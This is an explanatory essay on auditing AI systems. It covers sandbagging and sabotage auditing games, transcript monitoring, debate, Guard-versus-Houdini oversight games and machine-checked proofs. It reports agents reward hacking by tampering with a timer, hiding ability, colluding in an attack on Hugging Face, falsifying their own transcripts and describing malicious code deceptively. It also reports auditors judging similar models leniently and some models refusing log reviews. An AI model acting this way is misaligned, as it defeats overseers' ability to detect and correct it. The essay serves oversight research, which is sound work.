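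### Telling flawed models from sound ones

False alarms matter because a developer can't delay every release on a suspicion. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they hid part of their ability in tests. The other three had harmless peculiarities meant to attract suspicion.

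The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on the five models and classified one correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and labelled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

The results were more encouraging for getting accurate test scores. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full ability every time. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding its ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether it is there.

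The newest comparison of people with current models covers audits of AI research, not audits of models. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a researcher carried out 10 new experiments honestly and then produced 12 sabotaged versions, each meant to reach a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits. For each audit, they had 90 minutes of working time, the full record of the research, AI assistants, two AI-written audits, and permission to run their own experiments.

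The auditors did little better than guessing at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones. In a randomly chosen pair of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, the sabotaged project received the higher suspicion score 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The auditors fully identified only 17% of the planted flaws they had a chance to find.

| Auditor | Ranked the sabotaged project as more suspicious | Planted flaws fully identified |
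|---|---|---|
| People with AI assistance | 59% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73% | 32% |

The AI auditors did better even though they worked without the ready-made audits and couldn't run experiments. But their lead could be due to chance, because there were only ten experiments. Neither kind of auditor was good enough to rely on. Even after Shenoy and colleagues pooled every human and AI audit, 13 of the 33 flaws lacked a full diagnosis, including five that had distorted a main conclusion.

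More time helped the human auditors a little, if at all. Their score for ranking the projects rose from 51% after half an hour to 59% after an hour and a half, though this could be chance. This suggests that the auditors struggled because the flaws were hard to recognise, and not only because they were short of time. Honest research also contains mistakes, dead ends and odd choices, so finding one does not prove sabotage. The auditors' experience varied, and Shenoy and colleagues think that people with more knowledge of AI safety research might do much better.

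A saboteur who can choose which project to sabotage has a further advantage. The researcher had rated how easy each sabotaged project would be to audit, and no human or AI auditor identified a single flaw, even partially, in the two attacks expected to be hardest to catch. These results are consistent with Bowman's perfect score, since how well someone has hidden a flaw probably matters more than who looks for it.

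### Reading transcripts

Auditors also have to find misbehaviour in records of agents' past work. When METR investigated a hacking incident in 2026, it had to make sense of about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long, and had AI agents do much of the reading.

To measure how well AI models find known problems, METR (2025) assembled MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and labelled what the agent had done, and METR scored AI auditors only on these. The dataset includes 103 cases in which an agent cheated on a task without being prompted to. Unprompted sandbagging was much harder to find, so METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to hold back or sabotage its work, and had another model remove any mention of the instruction from Claude's reasoning.

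An AI auditor read each transcript and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. METR estimated that its staff could cope with a false-positive rate of about 5%, or one flag for every 20 harmless transcripts. At that rate, the best auditors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Some of the behavior they missed was obvious. In one run, an agent that was supposed to make a program faster tampered with the clock that timed it. The AI auditor gave the run a score of 0 and reported only legitimate improvements.

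A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two other recent models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs, though a different prompt might have avoided the refusals.

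Better models therefore seem to have helped much more with detecting reward hacking than with detecting sandbagging. One likely reason is that an agent that cheats has to do something, such as editing the program that scores it, and the transcript records this. An agent that holds back may leave no sign outside its reasoning for a better model to find. When METR hid the reasoning from the auditors, they became worse at detecting sandbagging, but their detection of reward hacking changed little.

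### A 5% false-positive rate on 100,000 transcripts

Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain sandbagging. An AI auditor that catches 80% of these will find 80 and miss 20. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,900 transcripts, it will raise 4,995 false alarms, and only 1.6% of its 5,075 flags will be correct.

If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, checking them all will take about 420 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work. Without the AI auditor, reading all 100,000 transcripts at the same speed would take more than 8,300 hours. The auditor would therefore reduce the time spent per real case found from 83 hours to a little over five.

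But five minutes per flag may be much too short. In the experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, people spent 90 minutes on each record and still did little better than guessing. At 90 minutes per flag, the checking would take about 7,600 hours, or nearly four years of one person's work.

A second AI auditor could check the flags first. If it has the same error rates as the first auditor and their mistakes are unrelated, it will pass on 64 real cases and about 250 false alarms, and miss 16 more real cases. One in five of the remaining flags is then real, and checking them at five minutes each takes 26 hours. The mistakes are unlikely to be completely unrelated, though, because two models will often flag the same harmless transcript.

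Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable for tasks that require catching nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second conclusion seems right when misbehaviour is common. If 10% of transcripts were bad, the auditor above would flag 12.5% of all transcripts, clearly more than the 5% it would flag if none were bad.

The share of transcripts an auditor flags is a poor guide to how common misbehaviour is when misbehaviour is rare, unless people also check the flags. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts are bad, and the auditor catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It would flag 5.075% of all transcripts, compared with 5% if none were bad. If the true false-positive rate were 5.1% and the company believed it was 5%, the company would mistake the extra false flags for more than 100 bad transcripts.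 Checking a random sample of the flags would give a much better estimate, as long as the people checking could tell which were real.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

All these success rates are for flaws that somebody planted or, in MALT's case, had already noticed. Other flaws may be harder or easier to find, so the rates could be too high or too low for them. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of it, which may make a planted flaw easier to find than one that arises gradually. Taylor and colleagues think their sandbagging models may have been harder to catch than natural ones in one respect. They trained the models directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason about it in writing that an auditor could have read.

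The evidence is thinnest for sandbagging, which may be the behaviour that auditors worry about most. METR found no severe natural examples, so the 80% detection rate comes from transcripts of models that were instructed to misbehave. METR warns that those examples are often obvious, and that real sandbagging might look exactly like the work of a weaker model, in which case nobody could detect it from a single transcript.

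This uncertainty affects how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a serious hidden flaw before an audit. If the audit would find 58% of such flaws, as the best AuditBench tool did, and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5%. If natural flaws are as hard to find as those in the hardest AuditBench models, where the success rate was 22%, a clean result lowers it only to about 8%.

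Auditors can also score well on planted flaws and still miss other problems. In the game that Bowman won, one of the two models without planted sabotage gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. An auditor could have classified all five models correctly without noticing this.

Tests on flaws that nobody planted are therefore valuable, and a few now exist. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small part of its weights to change. A model that already has the tendency needs less training to show the behaviour. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from an unmodified one, although the researchers had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly.

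The method also worked on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When only 5% of the adjustable weights could change, the model learned to do this openly about 64% as well as when all of them could. It did not learn at all to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs, neither of which anyone had seen it do. An auditor using this method doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour, but does have to suspect the behaviour already. In this case, other researchers had already found the behaviour with a large automated search for prompts. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

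## Who checks the AI auditors?

Suppose an AI auditor reads 1,000 transcripts and reports that they are harmless. Someone who has no time to read them, or couldn't judge them, needs a reason to believe the report. A second AI could check the first, but then the person needs a reason to believe the second, and adding a third raises the same problem. The regress ends only if people have grounds to trust an auditor without relying on another AI.

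People can have grounds for trusting an AI auditor without understanding how it works, as they do with a pocket calculator. The auditor may have a good record on transcripts whose contents people already know. People might also trust a verdict because a rival AI tried to refute it and failed, because unrelated auditors agree on it, or because the auditor is too weak to deceive anyone. But unlike a calculator, an AI auditor may recognise when it is being tested, and two auditors may cover for each other.

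### The investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI meant to keep its test agents isolated from one another, but in July 2026 about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and how far they trusted them.

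The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, one person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need about 65 years to read the transcripts. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents used about $400,000 worth of API credits (prepaid use of a model), which OpenAI supplied free, and wrote well over 1,000 pages. METR says a similar investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI.

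The AI analysts made mistakes that nobody caught for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed cases where agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and a later search found such falsifications in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. METR expects that other errors remain, and thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the ones it found.

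The analysts' judgment was a subtler problem. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in harmless-sounding terms, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to check, it said the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents had approved the change. METR found no sign that either analyst was lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed.

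Spot checks were difficult too. A message or line of reasoning often made little sense without a lot of context, and the analysts' reports were long and hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, but had no time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the searches.

The investigators' findings were more reliable on questions that had definite answers. An analyst traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them, and a person can confirm such a match by comparing the two. The investigators also had to estimate when each action happened, because the transcripts didn't record it. OpenAI gave them the exact times of 20 actions, and their estimates were all within a few minutes. These findings depend a good deal less on trusting Sol than the account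 of what the agents intended and how deceptive they were.

### Debate between AIs

The analyst that checked the first one's work had no particular incentive to find fault with it, and debate is one way to create that incentive. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AIs argue against each other in short statements, and that a person then decide which one gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the models by rewarding the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose when both AIs are equally capable.

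*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with a large code change. One model writes the code, and a critic claims that a particular function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first model defends the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version, not understand the whole change. In theory, a judge can use perfectly played debates to settle questions far too hard to work out alone, much as in interactive proofs.

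Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued over a question about a science-fiction story. The judge couldn't read the story but could see whether the debaters' quotations from it were real. After three rounds, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 78% when they questioned a single adviser and 60% with no help. AI judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% in the same three conditions. The AI judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made the single adviser more persuasive.

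Much of this gain may have come from the quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them, but where the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate did little or no better than the judge answering alone. If the single adviser could choose which answer to defend, judges were about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. That is a bad sign for AI-written audit reports, since an AI analyst that summarises a transcript for a busy reader is in effect a single adviser.

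Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger test with 507 people. The debates covered scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser had no clear effect. The judges were choosing between two answers, so even after the debate they did only modestly better than chance.

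AI judges mostly gained less than people. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. The paper's title overstates this contrast, because models that start at 85% have much less room to improve than people who start at 41%. Carro and colleagues also gave the models false starting beliefs, but in most set-ups they still found no gain comparable to the human one.

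Human judges have weaknesses that a debater could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026), 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, the tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one AI model. They also left the other side's statements unchanged, and an opponent who could point out the trick might have reduced its effect.

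Whether a critic helps also depends on what the judge does with the criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. A critic helped in three of five pairings of models, cutting the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so an auditor might get most of the benefit from a single independent critique.

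Debate may matter more during training, when a model has many chances to learn what its judge overlooks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy held up as training continued. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for right answers. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. They think a critic that fools the judge is probably the default result of such training.

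### Arguments too long to refute

A critic can win the argument about the code change because it knows where the flaw is, but some flaws are harder to find. Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people and concluded in 2020 that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, according to *Debate Update*, BlueDot Narrated's audio version of their report. They had no remedy at the time.

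Suppose a debater defends a false claim with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the wrong step. If the opponent challenges a step at random, that step will almost certainly be sound, and the judge will side with the liar. The opponent can object that the argument is too long to trust, but a liar could make the same objection to a long argument that is correct.

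One solution is to make the debater write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge, but that gives up most of the saved effort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way. In the example above, the estimator could give every step a 99.9% chance of being right. If the prover doesn't know which step is wrong either, it can't show that any of these estimates is mistaken, so the false argument fails.

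Some good arguments fail too. If all 1,000 steps are right, an estimate of 99.9% is only slightly too low for each, but together these underestimates leave the conclusion in serious doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates must not overturn the conclusion. They prove that an honest prover can win under this and other conditions. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than its opponent. The estimator's guarantee holds even for unstable arguments, so the rules err towards rejecting them. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly, and three of the authors later found and fixed the mistake.

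This advances the theory, but many claims that auditors care about may have no stable argument. For example, a developer's claim that an agent did nothing harmful in a million steps is false if even one step was harmful.

### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They treat it as a game between a Guard, which is usually the weaker model, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model plays both roles against many others and gets an Elo rating for each role, as chess players do. The chance that the Guard wins is

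*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

where *G* is the Guard's rating in that game and *H* is the Houdini's. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Houdini that is 400 points ahead leaves it with about 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. This let them estimate how well a Guard would do against a Houdini with a given lead in general ability. They also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next. A chain makes the gap in ability at each step smaller, but every step has to succeed. If three steps each succeed 80% of the time, independently of one another, all three succeed only 51% of the time.

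The table gives their estimates for a system with a 400-point lead in general ability, using the best number of links for each game.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
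| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who picked at random would score 50%. All four figures fall further as the gap widens. But in every game except Backdoor Code, greater general ability improved models' play as Guard more than their play as Houdini. If that holds for real oversight, developers gain a lot by keeping their auditors close in ability to the systems they check.

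The percentages are a poor forecast for real audits. The Houdinis were told to deceive, and no one had trained them to do it well. The hidden flaws in the code were often obvious to people, and describing an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. The debates assume that the debaters really oppose each other, but advanced models might cooperate to mislead the judge. The calculation for chains treats each link as independent, but a mistake at one link could carry over to the next. An auditor outside these games can often try again with other methods or call in a person.

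### Auditors that make the same mistakes

A second auditor helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If each auditor misses a share *m* of the bad cases, and their misses have a correlation of *r*, both will miss

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

of them. Take two auditors that each miss 20%, roughly what the best ones miss when they look for sandbagging. With unrelated mistakes (*r* = 0), only 4 bad cases in 100 get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 12 do, and if the auditors always miss the same cases, the second one is useless.

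Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven AI judges, some made up of one model and some mixed, and found that no way of combining the verdicts significantly improved accuracy. In single-model panels that discussed the question, outnumbered judges who were right switched to a wrong answer more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the right one, even though the judges who were right had been more confident. In mixed panels, the switch to the right answer was more common. This gives some support for mixing models but doesn't show that mixed panels give better verdicts. For human judges, by contrast, the best method tested was a vote weighted by confidence or a similar measure, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

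Models may also judge AIs like themselves too leniently. Elasky and colleagues cite research by Zheng and colleagues that lists AI judges' preference for their own output among their biases. The investigation at OpenAI gives a more worrying hint, because Sol read the other agents' transcripts too charitably and was itself one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. METR also searched the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human about what was happening. It found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

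Neither observation proves favouritism. Sol might be just as charitable to a model from another company, or to anyone whose reasoning it reads at length. In the incident, nobody had asked the agents to report on one another. Researchers could test for favouritism by giving the same transcripts, with the models' names removed, to auditors from several developers and comparing their verdicts with those of people. Hall and Thompson say they are beginning to study whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company.

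Using auditors from different developers seems worthwhile in the meantime, because the expense is small compared with the damage an undetected failure could do. It won't remove every shared mistake, since developers train their models on much of the same public text and in similar ways. It may also be hard to arrange, because a company may not want a competitor's model to read its most sensitive transcripts, and some models refuse to do this kind of work.

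### Weaker auditors, known cases and spot checks

Another proposal is to use an older, weaker model as the auditor. People have had longer to observe such a model, and it may be less able to carry out a hidden plan, but researchers can't fully explain even small models. A weaker model is also easier to fool. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge in their debate training, the model without a critic learned to exploit the judge faster, although an extra round of debate made up for the judge's weakness. A weak auditor is probably most useful for narrow claims, such as whether a quoted line is really in the transcript. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge will check the critic's claims.

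Planted cases give more direct evidence. If investigators add 60 transcripts with known misbehaviour to the ones an auditor reviews, and it finds all 60, they can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 5% of cases like those. They should plant questions of judgment as well as hidden facts. The malicious change with the harmless-sounding description would make a good test, because people already agree on what a fair summary of it must include. But the result is little evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant, and an auditor that recognised the planted cases could report them honestly while covering up others.

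Human spot checks don't have that weakness if the auditor can't predict what people will read, but they have to include material the auditor has cleared. The investigators at OpenAI mostly read passages their analysts had picked out, along with some chosen at random. Reading what an analyst picks out can expose a false alarm or a slanted summary, but not a case the analyst passed over. Random reading can find those cases, but slowly if they are rare. If 2% of the cleared transcripts are bad, a person has to read about 150 of them to have a 95% chance of finding one.

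Nobody can read 150 transcripts of two million tokens each. Epoch AI's staff can grade a model's work by hand because each piece is short enough to read carefully, and auditors of long agent runs need a way to reduce their material to that size. One way is to require an AI auditor to cite the exact passage behind every finding, so that a person can check it in minutes. This works when the auditor reports that an agent did something wrong, but not when it reports that the agent did nothing wrong, because there is then no passage to cite.

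## Can machine-checked proofs stand in for human understanding?

Unlike a cited passage, a mathematical proof can show that something never happens, because it covers every case at once. For example, the sum of two even numbers is never odd, because 2*a* + 2*b* is always 2(*a* + *b*). A computer can also check a proof by fixed rules, so people who rely on an AI's proof don't need a second AI to check it.

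### The small program people have to trust

Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most, and Rocq is popular for proofs about software. The user writes a statement, such as "for all whole numbers *a* and *b*, *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*", in the assistant's formal language. A person or an AI then supplies a proof. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

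Lean's kernel checks proofs but doesn't search for them or evaluate which ideas are promising, so it can be short enough for an expert to read. Programmers have also written independent kernels for Lean, so a mistake in one would probably be discovered when another rejected a proof it had accepted.

It doesn't matter how unreliable the author of a machine-checked proof is, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is therefore one of the best uses for language models, since a model that makes something up has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code.

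People still have to check what the proof assumes and what it proves. Lean can list the axioms behind any proof, which exposes an author who assumed the hard part. The theorem's statement needs more careful checking because its meaning depends on definitions. If somebody defined "prime number" so badly that no number qualified, Lean would accept a proof that every prime is larger than a million.

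### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills a larger share of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof he had completed with Samuel Ferguson. It had about 300 pages of text and relied on three gigabytes of computer programs and data. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right, but they could not certify all the computer calculations.

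Hales then started a project to rewrite the whole proof for proof assistants. The team finished more than a decade later, in August 2014, which removed the doubt about the calculations. The four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, has a similar history. Appel and Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that Georges Gonthier's version for Rocq followed in 2005 and took about 60,000 lines.

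The referees of the Kepler proof could not fully check it, mainly because there was so much of it. A proof assistant handles that volume well, but the checked proof still works through thousands of separate cases. Someone who knows that a proof assistant has accepted it can be sure the conjecture is true, but may have no better idea why.

### Two proofs from October 2026

*Our Days Are Numbered*, a January 2025 post on two theorists' blog, Computational Complexity, noted that mathematics has long, specialised proofs and few qualified people willing to check them. It predicted that AI would "in the near future" verify well-written proofs by translating them into Lean.

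On 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof was in Lean, and a week later OpenAI published both versions in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof of the Kepler conjecture took more than ten years to reach the same stage. The comparison is a little unfair, since the proofs are very different and Lean's library of finished mathematics has grown, but the delay between finding a proof and knowing it is correct has clearly shrunk.

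The same release refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which someone has to set *n* variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause offers three ways to satisfy it. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ, for some fixed *c* above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

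*n* × (log log *n*) / √(log *n*)

The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so whatever *c* is, the algorithm eventually beats 2ᶜⁿ.

The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper does. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but anyone who wants to use the stronger one has to check the paper's proof. So people still have to read the exact statement that the kernel accepted.

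Writing such statements can be surprisingly laborious. One step discussed in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) is that a computer can quickly combine a few simple logical operations. This is so obvious that an earlier post on the proof had not mentioned it, but proving it in Lean is very complicated because the user has to show it for an exact mathematical model of a computer. *Complexity and Lean* offered this as a reason why some of OpenAI's results lacked Lean proofs. However, OpenAI had released a Lean proof of the main example before the post appeared, and an update told readers to "maybe ignore this whole post".

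### Correct, but does anyone understand it?

Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog, said he had not verified the refutation but that it was "safe to assume" the hypothesis was false. That was a reasonable conclusion given a Lean proof and a separate refutation by Anthropic, and he did not need to understand the argument to reach it.

People soon understood a good deal of the argument, though, since they could shorten it, extend it and say where it stops working. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, and Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed a new consequence for another part of the theory. Fortnow pointed out that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. A month later, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

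People may still come to understand a proof when AI helps them study it. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson describes how the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz worked with several colleagues and GPT-6 Astra to study another of OpenAI's proofs, of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. Moshkovitz then explained the proof in two whiteboard talks, and Aaronson thinks she probably understands it as well as anyone.

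These cases are encouraging, but they are also the results experts cared about most. On 6 October OpenAI had released 712 papers at once. If each took four experts two weeks to understand, the whole set would take more than 100 person-years. OpenAI calls its later manuscripts "a form of raw research data", and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. For the refutation, it recruited Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams.

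People could check a proof without understanding it long before AI. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student in 1985 on a difficult manuscript, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing", he writes. He understood the result only years later, after writing a different proof with a colleague. He also admits that he gave up on fully understanding several famous theorems and trusted those who had read them. Checking proofs in Lean makes that kind of trust much safer, but it also removes one of the main reasons people had for working through a proof, which was to find out whether it was right.

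### Asking authors to explain their papers

For its 2026 edition, STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, ran an *Experimental Program* that offered authors feedback from a tool based on Google's Gemini, partly to help them find technical mistakes. For 2027, the programme committee is more worried about comprehension, so it has changed the conference's rules. The committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

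The new rules are experimental. Every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Nobody may submit more than five. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The previous two editions drew about 800 submissions each. Despite the limit, the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026.

A video is a weak test of an author's understanding, because the author could read out a script that an AI wrote, and live questions are harder to prepare for. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a group of theory faculty who want hiring departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test the candidate's understanding of them, for example in a blackboard talk. This is close to the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI companies. It is only practical at scale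 if committees look at fewer papers, which is presumably why the group asks for that first.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Proof assistants can also check claims about programs, but this used to be too expensive for most software. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work of verifying it at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code.

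*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, short programs that feed a library large amounts of arbitrary data to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the expected result of each test into a formal statement about the compiled program and wrote a proof of it, and Rocq's kernel checked the proof. According to *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026), the work took a few weeks and covers 239 tests. For each test, no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

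No amount of testing could establish that, since the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. Even heavy testing can miss a lot, as when five million automated runs failed to detect the flaw in FFmpeg. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). In those cases the proof applies to the repaired program, so it doesn't protect users of the old version.

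Nobody is going to read these proofs, whose total length OpenNET puts at about 180 million lines and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts at a billion. Even at the lower figure, reading one line per second would take about 25 working years. That doesn't matter if the kernel that checks the proofs is trusted, and machine-checked proof is the best answer anyone has to the problem of volume.

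Most of the new project's proofs show less than seL4's, however. The seL4 team proved that its code does what a detailed description says it should do. Claude mostly proved that programs don't crash, and a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. In a few cases Claude proved more, including that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard. The proofs assume that a program runs in a single thread on a simplified model of the processor and of Linux, and they don't cover faulty hardware. Claude could not find proofs for some tests.

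### A sorting program that returns nothing

"It doesn't crash" is an unusually convenient specification because it is the same for every program. Most requirements are particular to one program, and somebody has to write them down. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, an obvious specification is that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it. But a program that always returns an empty list also meets this specification, and a proof assistant would accept a proof that it does.

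The specification for a sorting program must also require every number to appear in the output exactly as often as in the input. If it required only that every number in the input appear in the output, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. A program that meets the full specification could still take a century to finish or send a copy of the list to a third party, because the specification doesn't cover running time or data sharing.

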